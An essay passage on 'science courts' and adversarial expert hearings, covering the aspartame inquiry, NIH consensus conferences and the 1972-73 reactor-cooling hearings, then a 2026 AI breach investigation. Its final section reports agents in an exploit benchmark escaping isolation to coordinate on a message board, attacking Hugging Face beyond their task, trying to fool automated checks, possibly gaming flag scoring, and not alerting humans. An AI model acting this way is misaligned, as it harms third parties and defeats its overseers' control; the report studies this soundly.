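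Kantrowitz later concluded that elected officials had no interest in an institution that would limit their freedom to state the facts as they liked. As the science court's inventor, he might be expected to blame officials, but Field offers some support for his view. In 1997 a court ruled that National Academy of Sciences committees advising federal agencies had to obey the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the open-meetings law at issue in the climate lawsuit. Congress took four days to pass a bill exempting them.

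### Trials outside government

Without a government trial of the science court, Mazur and Kantrowitz ran small trials at universities. At Syracuse, Mazur took up a dispute about whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines endangered health. The scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings in New York State but had never discussed their disagreements with each other.

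Mazur asked Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, who believed there was a hazard, for a list of their factual claims. He sent it to their opponents, who complained that the claims were vague and impossible to test. Becker and Marino rewrote the list, and their opponents generally found the new version much better. One side realized it had misunderstood the other's position, and making a claim more precise or less extreme resolved some disagreements. Mazur stopped there, without holding a hearing.

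Kantrowitz held hearings at Berkeley and Dartmouth on the chemicals that had leaked into the Love Canal neighbourhood and on the "Star Wars" missile defence system. The hearings were more like university seminars than trials.

The claims still in dispute after this process were always ones nobody could settle, usually for lack of data. Mazur concluded that the judges were unnecessary, since they would only report that the question had no answer yet. He would keep a referee to help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about. Field is less sure. He argues that people who benefit from the status quo have little reason to bargain, so it may matter that a third party can declare their evidence inadequate.

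Mazur also noticed that the side losing the policy fight always wanted to take part, while the winning side always needed persuading, which supports Field. An AI developer that faces no binding rules would be on the winning side, so a voluntary court might never hear from the company that holds the evidence.

In the late 1970s, Minnesota nearly held a science court on a power line that farmers were fighting. The plan failed largely because the two sides could not agree on the court's terms. The farmers also wanted to argue about whether anyone needed the line, which a court confined to scientific facts cannot decide.

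The Federation of American Scientists later organised a similar exercise to advise the World Bank on a policy related to global warming. In *Science Court*, a letter to *The Scientist*, Kates recalls that he had thought Kantrowitz's idea worth trying but came away from this exercise "much discouraged". He mentions its "litigious, adversarial nature". This is one participant's impression, and it does not establish whether the bank learned anything.

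### The questions about aspartame

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved aspartame, made by G. D. Searle, in July 1974. John Olney, a psychiatrist who had studied how certain amino acids damage animals' brains, and James Turner, a consumer lawyer, formally objected. They waived their legal right to a formal hearing on condition that the FDA set up a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of three outside scientists that the agency's rules allowed but it had never used. Searle agreed to delay selling the product.

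The hearing did not take place until 1980. A preliminary audit had raised doubts about Searle's animal research, so the FDA suspended the approval in December 1975. The agency and a group of university pathologists then spent more than two years checking the records of 15 key studies, and concluded that they were authentic. Kantrowitz's plan did not include a check of this kind, but someone with access to the records has to verify a company's figures before opposing experts argue about what they mean.

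*Aspartame* (1981), the FDA commissioner's final decision, describes how the agency chose the board. Olney, Searle and the FDA's Bureau of Foods nominated candidates. The acting commissioner picked Walle Nauta, a brain scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as chairman. The other members were Peter Lampert, a pathologist, and Vernon Young, a nutritional biochemist also at MIT.

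The FDA asked the board whether aspartame, alone or with the flavouring glutamate, risked causing brain damage, and whether it might cause brain tumours in rats. The agency had added the tumour question at Olney's request, over the Bureau's objections. The board also had to say whether the FDA should allow aspartame and on what conditions, a task that went beyond what Kantrowitz had wanted scientist-judges to do.

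The board heard three days of testimony, mainly from Olney, Searle and the Bureau. Scientists rather than lawyers asked all the questions, according to Jasanoff's *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* (1993).

### What the board found

On brain damage, the board could compare the amount of aspartame people would eat with the amount that might hurt them. Aspartame contains phenylalanine, an amino acid found in ordinary protein. Sustained, very high blood levels of it can cause mental retardation, especially in an unborn child. The danger level was 100 micromoles per decilitre of blood for most people and 50 for pregnant women. The heaviest users were likely to consume about 34 milligrams of aspartame per kilogram of body weight a day. When adults swallowed that amount at once, their phenylalanine level rose from 6 to 11. To reach 50, a 60-kilogram adult would have to take about 600 sweetener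 tablets at one sitting.

Aspartame's other main component, aspartic acid, had damaged animals' brains at extremely high doses. The board set the danger level using the infant mouse, the most sensitive case known, and still found a wide margin of safety. It concluded that aspartame would not cause brain damage. People with phenylketonuria, who must restrict their phenylalanine, would need a warning on the label.

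The FDA treated an additive that caused cancer at any dose as unsafe, so a margin of safety could not resolve the question about tumours. The argument depended on how often rats of the strain Searle had used develop brain tumours without eating aspartame. The board gave most weight to published studies that found rates of 0.09%, 0.6% and 0.7%. Among Searle's untreated rats, 7 out of 356 (about 2%) had such tumours.

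If the true rate was 0.7%, a group of 356 rats should have had two or three tumours, and chance alone would produce seven or more only about 1.4% of the time. The comparison rats never ate aspartame, so it could not have caused their tumours, but the unusual result made the board doubt that Searle's studies could show the sweetener was safe. In one of the two main studies, the board also saw signs that tumours became more common at higher doses and appeared earlier.

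In October 1980 the board decided that the evidence did not rule out brain tumours and even suggested that aspartame might cause them. It withdrew the approval until Searle had done more animal tests. UPI (1987) reports that the vote was 3 to 0.

### Why the commissioner overruled it

A board's ruling had the same legal status as an administrative judge's first decision, so the parties could appeal to the commissioner. Olney, Searle and the Bureau each objected to the parts that went against them. In July 1981 the new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, upheld the finding on brain damage and reversed the one on tumours.

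Hayes thought the board had used the wrong background rate. The published studies with low rates had flaws, and researchers are much more likely to miss a tumour than to record one that isn't there. Other data gave rates of 2.2% and 3.2%. The 2.2% came from the National Cancer Institute, which had found 8 tumours in 368 untreated rats of the same strain and from the same supplier as Searle's. That work also involved the laboratory Searle had used. By that measure, the tumour rate in Searle's untreated rats was normal.

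Hayes therefore concluded that the best test was to compare the treated rats with the untreated rats in the same study. By that test, one of the two main studies showed no effect, which nobody at the hearing disputed. In the other, the apparent effect of dose depended largely on a single unusual tumour that appeared very early. Hayes also found that the board had made factual errors in concluding that tumours appeared sooner in treated rats.

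Hayes drew further support from a Japanese study of a different strain, which seemed to show no increase in brain tumours. The study had arrived after the board's ruling, and he acknowledged that the parties had not had a chance to criticise it. His decision therefore relied partly on evidence that had not received the scrutiny the procedure was meant to provide.

Hayes had the better argument about the background rate, since the Cancer Institute's rats were such a close match. But the law required Searle to establish a "reasonable certainty" that aspartame was harmless, not just that it was more likely safe than not. If the evidence was inconclusive, the company might have to do more tests. How much doubt "reasonable certainty" allows depends partly on how cautious one wants to be.

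Hayes's advisers disagreed about this. According to UPI, Satya Dubey, a statistician on the six-member team reviewing the case for the commissioner, called the tumour data "worrisome" and would not recommend approval. Two other statisticians on the team agreed that Searle had not met the standard. UPI also noted that Hayes had been in office for less than three months. GAO, the audit office of Congress, investigated and found no evidence that anyone had pressed him to approve the product. Twelve of the 69 scientists who answered GAO's questionnaire had major concerns about aspartame's safety.

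Observers drew opposite lessons from the inquiry. Jasanoff, a scholar of science policy, credits the board with exposing the scientific disagreements, but thinks it was too separate from the regulatory decision to give the agency an authoritative basis for acting. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended in 1985 that future boards separate science from policy as far as possible.

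The second lesson fits the record better. The board's instructions had already mixed the two by requiring it to say whether the FDA should allow aspartame. If the board had instead reported what Searle's results implied at background rates of 0.7% and 2.2%, and how plausible each rate was, Hayes would still have needed to choose between the rates. But readers could have seen more easily where he disagreed with the board about rats and where he was willing to accept more doubt.

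The FDA convened a second board in 1983, on the injectable contraceptive Depo-Provera. Some analysts thought the boards cost too much for what they produced. A study for ACUS blamed much of the cost and delay on management problems that the FDA could fix, and ACUS suggested more administrative help for board members. The commissioner can still convene a board under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public Hearing Before a Public Board of Inquiry* (1979).

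### Judges without advocates

A gentler version of the science court lasted much longer. In 1977, while Congress was arguing about new medical technologies, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began holding consensus conferences on whether particular treatments were safe and effective. They continued until 2013. In *Consensus Development at NIH* (1993), Jacoby, who watched the programme closely, names the science court as its inspiration.

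A conference typically lasted three days. *Consensus Development in Biomedicine* describes a jury of experts that had to answer questions fixed in advance. Speakers presented the evidence, and other interested people could give their views. According to the National Academies, the format was modeled on the courtroom, the scientific meeting and the town meeting.

NIH had kept the judges and dropped the debate between case managers, which is nearly the reverse of what Mazur came to recommend. This format suits doctors who need usable advice quickly. But a panel that has to agree within three days is under the same pressure to smooth over differences as any other consensus panel, and no one is assigned to challenge the draft. Jacoby thought the conferences would have met their aims better if they had followed the science court more closely.

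### Whether facts separate from values

A 1993 report issued under Vice President Al Gore, which Field quotes, said the science court "withered on the vine" largely because people doubted that anyone could separate scientific issues from policy.

Jasanoff gives the most developed version of this objection. She argues that scientists settle disputes partly by negotiating which methods to trust, and that this is harder in science done for regulators, where deadlines are short, stakes are high and the standards of good work are in dispute. Experts can disagree in good faith because of their training. One of her examples is whether researchers may compare treated animals with animals from past experiments or only with those in the same experiment, which is very close to what divided Hayes from the board. Experts also differ in whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a missed danger, and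 this affects how they interpret the same data.

Mazur replies that neither he nor Kantrowitz ever had serious trouble separating facts from values in practice. For example, whether the chemicals at Love Canal made the neighbours ill is a different question from what the government owed them. He accepts that all science involves values, but thinks a court only needs to remove the values on which the two sides differ, because those they share do not distort the comparison.

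He is right that organisers can word a factual question, but a judge who has to answer yes or no must first decide how strong the evidence should be, and that depends on which mistake would be worse. Judges could avoid much of this by giving a probability and leaving the threshold to the official. For example, they might estimate a 10% chance that an AI model could give a novice real help with a biological weapon, and a minister could then decide whether that was too high.

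### Exaggeration, cost and false equality

Critics also feared that a contest would make scientists exaggerate. Jasanoff argues that when experts have money or ideology at stake, a hearing encourages them to pick apart each other's claims, so their views never converge. She prefers the way the FDA handled sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe and sometimes fatal reactions. An expert panel proposed warning labels in a draft report, then held a public meeting with consumer groups, industry and scientists. The panel concluded from the meeting that labels were not enough, and it recommended a ban on some uses, such as on fresh produce at salad bars. The FDA agreed, and nobody seriously objected.

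The sulfites case is good evidence that a panel can learn from an open meeting. It is weaker evidence against a science court, since people may accept an answer even if it is wrong. The sulfites dispute was also easier, because everyone could see that some people were getting ill. Mazur's trials, in which contact between opponents reduced disagreement, suggest that exchanging written claims may help more than confrontation. But unlike Searle and Olney, his participants were not fighting over a product's approval during the exercise.

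Another worry is that hearings can take too long. The usual example, which Field retells, is a formal FDA hearing on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts. It lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript. The aspartame board needed only three days of testimony, perhaps because scientists asked the questions. In earlier American nuclear regulatory hearings, lawyers had cross-examined experts for months.

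Cross-examination does not always catch mistakes either. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) recounts the trial of Sally Clark, an English solicitor accused of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician testified that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had taken the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543, and multiplied it by itself. That is correct only if the deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. Treating four assessors who share their data as four separate sources is the same error. By Sevier's account, the lawyers and judge missed the paediatrician's error at the trial, several appeal judges missed it later, and Clark spent more than three years in prison.

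Giving each side one case manager and equal time also increases the risk of false equality. The judges can say in their report that a fringe claim failed, but many people will see only the hearing. The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk replies that open argument shows people the limits of a dispute, because they can see what neither side is claiming. For example, scientists who disagree about vaccination policy do not usually say that vaccines don't work. This reply depends on who chooses the scientists, since an organiser could easily find one who says vaccines don't work.

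### A citizen jury

Pamuk nevertheless wants to revive the court, and explains how in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, an interview about her book *Politics and Expertise*. She thinks Kantrowitz was wrong to separate facts from values and to let only scientists take part. Her court would debate a choice between two policies, such as a strict or a looser lockdown during the Covid-19 pandemic. Scientists for each option would present their evidence and question each other, which should show how uncertain each side's case is. A jury of randomly selected citizens would then choose which policy to propose.

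Her main example is American advice on masks in early 2020. Senior officials all told the public that masks did not help, although scientists were privately debating the evidence. When the officials reversed their advice in April, she argues, many people no longer trusted them. She believes open disagreement would have done less damage than a confident statement that turned out to be wrong.

That seems plausible, but the same example shows that her court would be difficult to use in an emergency. The officials reversed their advice within weeks, and it would have been hard to recruit advocates, choose a jury and hold a hearing in that time. Letting scientists on the official committee publish their disagreements would have been quicker.

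Pamuk's jurors would have a mandate that Kantrowitz's judges lacked, because citizens are entitled to decide how much risk they will accept. But they would be worse at judging the science. Pamuk agrees that better scientific education would be critical, though she does not think jurors would need to be experts. Weaker judges would also give advocates more reason to exaggerate, as in the formal models of advocacy. And a choice between two policies leaves out any third that might be better than both. One possible compromise is to have scientist-judges report on the disputed facts before citizens choose a policy.

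### What would make people accept a court

Sevier, a legal scholar with training in psychology, asks why the science court was so unpopular. He is concerned with lawsuits rather than government policy. In his view, people support a court when they believe it gets the answer right and gives them a proper say. He argues that earlier proposals, which relied on specialist judges or hand-picked jurors, pursued accuracy at the expense of giving people a proper say.

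His redesigned court combines features of both procedures. The court appoints and vets the expert witnesses, and the judges and their clerks know some science. As in ordinary American trials, a jury decides the case and each party's lawyer can cross-examine the experts.

Sevier tested his argument in four studies. The first two, on civil and criminal cases, examined what makes people see a procedure as accurate and what makes them see it as legitimate. He found that people judge the two separately, and that a feature which improves one judgement need not improve the other. In the third study, litigants significantly preferred his court to other ways of protecting the quality of scientific evidence. In the fourth, they also rated it as more accurate and more legitimate.

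These results suggest that it would be a mistake to keep the affected parties out of a hearing that people have to trust. But Sevier measured how accurate people thought the procedure was, not how often it reached the right answer. A court could score well on his scales while regularly getting the science wrong.

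## The 1972 to 1973 hearings on reactor cooling

In 1972, eight years before the aspartame board met, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began a much longer and rougher hearing on how well a reactor's emergency cooling must work. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power. No one was going to destroy a full-size reactor to test the cooling, so the AEC had to rely on computer calculations and small experiments.

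Cross-examination revealed that several of the AEC's own specialists doubted the rules the agency was defending. Primack and von Hippel (1974) give the fullest account cited here, in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*. They openly side with the scientists who challenged the AEC, but they quote the transcript at length.

### Whether the water would arrive in time

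A large reactor of the period held about a hundred tons of uranium inside tens of thousands of thin metal tubes, called fuel rods. Water flowing between the rods carried off the heat and kept the wall of each tube, the cladding, at about 600°F (315°C). If a large pipe broke and the water escaped, the chain reaction would stop, but radioactive decay would still produce enough heat to melt the fuel. The emergency core cooling system was supposed to refill the core with water within about a minute. If it failed, the molten core could burn through its steel vessel and release radioactive gas over a wide area.

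Engineers had designed these systems almost entirely with simplified computer programs, known as codes. In late 1970 the AEC tested a very small model of a reactor at its station in Idaho. Steam rushing out through the broken pipe swept the emergency water out with it. The model differed too much from a real reactor to show that a real system would fail. But the codes had predicted that the water would cool the model, and the AEC was using such codes to judge real reactors.

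The codes also assumed that the fuel rods would keep their shape. In experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, rods swelled and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below those the AEC was prepared to allow. Swollen rods can block the channels that the cooling water flows through. The AEC stopped funding the experiments in June 1971, soon after these results began to appear.

That same month it issued interim criteria for emergency cooling. The best known limited the calculated cladding temperature to 2,300°F (1,260°C). Every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could meet the criteria.

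### Parties, documents and an "instant expert"

The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group based at MIT, took up the issue while opposing a licence for the Pilgrim reactor near Boston. Other groups raised it elsewhere, and the AEC decided to deal with it in a single national hearing. The AEC first planned to treat the result as advice, but after negotiating with the objectors' lawyers, it agreed to base its decision on the hearing's record and to allow cross-examination.

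The final rule (Federal Register, 1974) lists the main participants: the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of electric utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of about 60 organisations and individuals. The hearing took 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The AEC was both a party to the dispute and its judge. A three-member board of AEC employees presided (Ford and Kendall, *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, 1974), and the AEC's commissioners made the final decision.

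The utilities' main expense was delay, since each month they waited to start up new reactors would cost them millions of dollars. The objectors were short of people. Henry Kendall, the MIT physicist who did their technical analysis, could not leave his teaching for months. Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties, and Myron Cherry, a lawyer, did much of the questioning. Industry lawyers argued that Ford was unqualified, and one board member called him an "instant expert", but the board let him continue provisionally.

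The AEC refused to let the objectors subpoena documents or witnesses. When they threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, it released most of the internal memos they had asked for, and these showed that its staff had serious doubts. Other papers arrived at Cherry's office in unmarked envelopes. An AEC lawyer also mistakenly gave Ford a sheet of advice for witnesses that included "Never disagree with established policy."

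### What the AEC's experts said

Morris Rosen headed the branch that analysed how reactor systems perform, and Robert Colmar was his deputy. Four weeks before the interim criteria came out, they had told the task force drafting them that its whole approach was wrong. They argued that the codes were not good enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. In the hearing, Rosen said the agency was disregarding the view of probably a majority of the knowledgeable people available to its regulatory staff. Colmar wanted reactors to run at reduced power until there was better experimental evidence.

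Cherry asked whether any member of the task force could not personally support its official testimony. Norman Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one variable in the codes were 20% lower, an approved cooling system might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses had testified that a 20% error was within the uncertainty of measurement. Stephen Hanauer, who led the task force, disagreed with Lauben about the safety margin. Cherry then asked which of them understood that area better, and Hanauer said Lauben did.

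P. L. Rittenhouse, the metallurgist whose fuel-rod experiments the AEC had cancelled, submitted bland written testimony. In person he criticised the criteria sharply and said that many colleagues shared his concerns. When asked to back this up, he read out 28 names. They included William Cottrell, the director of nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, who had written to the AEC that his group was not certain the criteria would ensure effective cooling. One of Cottrell's superiors had then tried to get the letter back, calling it a draft, but Cottrell's testimony showed that it was not.

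Curtis Haire managed safety research in Idaho for an AEC contractor. He testified that his laboratory had been forced to omit from its reports almost all discussion of what the failed cooling tests meant for real reactors, because the AEC wanted to avoid questions from the public. Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development division, more or less accepted that his office censored reports. He thought reports should stick to facts and leave out speculation.

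This testimony showed that dissent was common among people who knew the subject, but it did not show how common. Rittenhouse chose the names on his list, and his colleagues' doubts may have varied widely in strength. Someone who thinks a cooling system lacks adequate proof may still expect it to work.

Speaking out could also harm a career. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post just before the hearing began. Haire lost his job managing safety research after he testified, though his superiors denied that this was a reprisal. The AEC's procedure did not protect staff after they testified, which an agency needs to do if it wants honest testimony from them.

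### What ordinary review had missed

An AEC expert panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, had already examined the interim criteria. Its *Report on Interim Acceptance Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1972) found them adequate for interim use. It added that some provisions "may not be conservative", meaning they might not err on the safe side, and called for more experiments. But it didn't identify those provisions or explain how serious the problem might be.

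In October 1972, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972) submitted sworn answers to the objectors' written questions, although the AEC refused to let the committee's members testify. During the proceedings, the committee cited fifteen parameters that had not been proved conservative. Such a specific list is much more useful to a regulator than a warning that some provisions might be weak.

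The hearing's discoveries were partly due to the documents. Rosen and Colmar had already written down their objections, and anyone with their memo could have published it. Questioning mattered more for things nobody had written down, such as Hanauer's admission that the dissenter knew more than Hanauer did. It also drew out people who would have been reluctant to volunteer their views. Kendall told the board that the laboratory scientists had the knowledge but that nobody was hearing them. They wanted the truth known but worked for the agency that preferred to keep it quiet, and the objectors gave them a reason to speak.

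Much of this could have been learned with less effort. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, complained to the AEC's chairman that the agency had not properly involved its laboratories in writing the criteria. If the AEC had consulted them and published a minority statement from Rosen and Colmar, the hearing could have started with the technical disagreement instead of taking months to uncover it. But the AEC had little reason to do either before outsiders challenged it.

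### Theatre and delay

The industry hoped to succeed at the hearing partly by discrediting the critics. Its lawyers argued for days over Ford's qualifications, and an AEC staff member invited a *New York Times* reporter to watch Kendall's expected humiliation. A lawyer for Westinghouse, the largest reactor manufacturer, announced that he would test Kendall on 24 technical disciplines, but he got through only two. Kendall lost fifteen pounds during nearly two weeks of questioning but suffered no serious setback.

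The objectors had done the same to Shaw. When Ford asked him about the experiments behind his written testimony, Shaw could not say which documents he had consulted. *Nucleonics Week*, a trade paper, reported that the objectors had "verbally floored" him in a "theatrical" day of questioning. The episode was a good reason to discount Shaw's confidence in the criteria, but it was not evidence about how water behaves in an overheated core. A better-prepared official could have defended the same criteria without being any more likely to be right.

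The complaint about delay was also partly justified. The commissioners did not decide until December 1973, almost two years after the hearing opened. But the interim criteria stayed in force, and in autumn 1972, while the hearing was still unfinished, the AEC told its local licensing boards to disregard the cooling issue and go ahead with seventeen new plants. It argued that the country badly needed the power and that the plants were safe enough. The objectors felt betrayed, and Kendall concluded that the hearing had mainly served to keep the question out of licensing cases while the reactors were built.

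The courts accepted the AEC's approach. In 1974 a federal appeals court upheld Pilgrim's licence and thought that predicting the effect of criteria the AEC had not yet settled was too speculative to be useful, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974). The Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. NRC* (1975) records that a year later the same court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down 20 plants or make them run at lower power. The long hearing was therefore harder on the critics than on the industry, whose reactors could start under the interim rules. A regulator that expects a hearing to last for years has to decide what companies may do in the meantime, and that decision can matter more than the final ruling.

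### The new rule

By the end, all the manufacturers except General Electric wanted weaker criteria. Ford and Kendall thought there was no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors. The commissioners largely adopted the regulatory staff's proposal, which was slightly stricter than the interim criteria.

The new rule lowered the limit on calculated cladding temperature from 2,300°F to 2,200°F (1,204°C). It also limited oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point, because oxidation makes the metal brittle. Calculations now had to allow for cladding that swelled or burst, the problem the Oak Ridge experiments had revealed.

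The AEC argued in the Federal Register that the required calculations were deliberately pessimistic. For example, companies had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, and that radioactive decay produced 20% more heat than a proposed industry standard implied. The AEC thought that the calculations also underestimated how much heat the escaping water would carry away, and that this probably made the calculated temperatures several hundred degrees too high.

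Kendall called the changes largely cosmetic, which seems too harsh. According to a later paper from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, operators in many cases had to limit the power in parts of the core to stay under 2,200°F. But the paper doesn't show how much difference the 100-degree cut made by itself. Kendall's main complaint was also about missing experiments, and changing the temperature limit couldn't make up for those.

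The hearing probably had more effect on how the AEC organised its research. In May 1973 its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research on conventional reactors away from Shaw's division, and obtained his resignation a few weeks later. A senator had proposed such a separation the year before, without success. Ray's arrival also contributed to the change.

### What the experiments found

The AEC had planned more realistic tests in Idaho, at a small working reactor called the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility. Its first test with nuclear fuel took place in December 1978, after most of the plants in dispute had been built. In the early large-break tests, water unexpectedly rewetted the whole core soon after the break and cooled the fuel. The codes had not predicted this accurately.

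In a later test, L2-5, the engineers prevented this early cooling to create a harsher accident. The cladding reached 1,479°F (804°C), 721°F below the legal limit. The emergency system started after 17 seconds, and by 65 seconds it had flooded the core and cooled the fuel.

Each side had therefore been partly right. The codes could not describe an accident accurately, as the objectors had claimed, but in these tests they erred on the safe side, as the AEC had hoped. This result does not justify the AEC's confidence in 1971, when the agency did not yet have the evidence. The test reactor was also much smaller than commercial reactors, so engineers still needed codes to apply the results to them.

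The argument over the limit continues. In 2021 the NRC rejected two petitions claiming that parts of the cooling rules were not cautious enough (*Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*, 2021). The following year, according to an NRC notice, another petitioner asked the agency to abolish the temperature limit. People can attack the limit from both sides partly because the temperature and oxidation limits were stand-ins for the real aim, which was to keep the core in a shape that water could cool (*Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution*).

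### One official estimate: the Reactor Safety Study

During the hearing, the AEC began work on a single official estimate of how likely serious accidents were. Norman Rasmussen, an MIT professor, and Saul Levine of the AEC directed the project, which took three years and cost $3 million, according to an NRC history. The NRC published the final version in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

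Rasmussen's team worked out the chains of failures that could lead to an accident, estimated the probability of each failure and combined the probabilities. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 10,000 years and the emergency pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If the two failures are independent, a break without cooling happens once in a million years. But if an earthquake could break the pipe and disable the pump together, the true risk is much higher, and treating the failures as independent would be the same mistake that helped to convict Sally Clark.

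The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that Hanauer had wondered beforehand whether the AEC dared attempt such a study before it knew how to do one. When a draft appeared in 1974, the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club told the AEC that the draft seriously underestimated the hazards, as Gruss (1974) reported in *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*. The final study put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Its executive summary made the danger to the public look very small compared with other hazards.

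Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, especially its summary. The NRC then set up an outside review in July 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis, which produced *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978). The group was mixed. It included Herbert Kouts, who had run the AEC's safety research after Shaw lost control of it, and von Hippel, who had co-written the sympathetic account of Ford and Kendall.

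Lewis's group praised the study's method of tracing chains of failures, but found some of the calculations "indefensible" and criticised the summary for its soothing tone. Lewis said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

A country with 100 reactors, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of a core melting in a given year, should expect a melted core about once in 200 years. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the interval could be from 20 to 2,000 years. A government might reasonably accept a melted core every 2,000 years but not one every 20, so it could not decide what to do from the central figure alone.

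In January 1979, the NRC (1979) responded with a policy statement that withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary, agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate, and warned against uncritical use of its absolute risk figures. In *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, Chilk (1979) passed on an order to send the criticism to every known recipient of the study and attach it to all future copies. The correction was unusually thorough for an official body, but it came more than three years after the study was published.

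The electric power industry's research institute accepted most of the criticisms but not the conclusion about the study's risk estimates. In *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, it argued that the study had most likely overstated the risk and that, if it had understated it, the error was less than a factor of four.

Lewis's group found the false precision in about fourteen months, without cross-examining anyone. Its members could read the calculations, and they included people from different sides of the nuclear debate. That was enough to find errors in a published study, but it might not have been in 1972, when the AEC was still withholding memos and editing its laboratories' reports.

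Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water leaked out. The emergency system worked, but operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back its flow. Much of the core melted. The hearings had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. The Reactor Safety Study had presented its estimates with false precision, but it had given more weight to small leaks and human error.

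## AI evidence before investigators and legislatures in 2026

The Freedom of Information Act, which helped critics of the reactor rules get the AEC's memos, covers federal agencies but not private companies. Anyone who wanted to check a claim about an unreleased AI model in 2026 therefore usually had to ask the developer for the evidence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, OpenAI let a few outsiders look at the evidence.

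On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the breach, and METR and Redwood Research jointly published a 91-page one. Forlini (2026) compares the two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and notes that Hugging Face had released its own account in July, with more technical detail than OpenAI's. There were therefore three separate accounts of the breach, although only Hugging Face had its own records to work from.

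### What the two August reports agree on

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can break into a piece of software through one specified flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them communicated anyway on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

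OpenAI and the outside investigators both traced the trouble partly to tasks that the agents could not solve in the permitted way. Wijk and his colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

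Oddly, fewer tasks were unsolved than were supposed to be impossible. One possible explanation is that OpenAI's scoring checked only whether the flag was right, so a model could get credit for an impossible task by finding the flag some other way. If so, some of the test's past scores overstate what the models can legitimately do.

Both reports also describe agents that tried hard to fool automated checks but rarely seemed to try to fool people. This is only mildly reassuring, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

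### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The investigators reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July that set seven questions, including what the agents had done, how they had reasoned and whether they had concealed their actions. OpenAI chose the period to examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms.

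OpenAI had requested the last of the seven questions, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The investigators concluded that it had, and their evidence is good. But of the seven answers, this one was the most likely to shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to someone else's test.

At first the investigators had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could easily have left out agents that behaved differently. When the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for traces of the message board. The investigators already had some of these.

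They then tested whether the set was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and checking whether the agents that wrote them appeared in the transcripts. They estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. An outside reader can trust that figure much more than a company's assurance that it has handed over everything relevant.

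The investigators were unpaid but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's model. They also disclosed that they had worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their conclusions, but an investigator who depends on companies for future invitations is less free than a court-appointed expert.

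OpenAI limited the investigators' public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had contained more than a hundred. It also removed some information about how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators marked such gaps, so readers know roughly what is missing and can ask for it. They also stated that OpenAI had made no unmarked redactions that were important to their conclusions.

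The investigation's biggest weakness was in its analysis of the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), far too much for three people to read in six days. So the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack.

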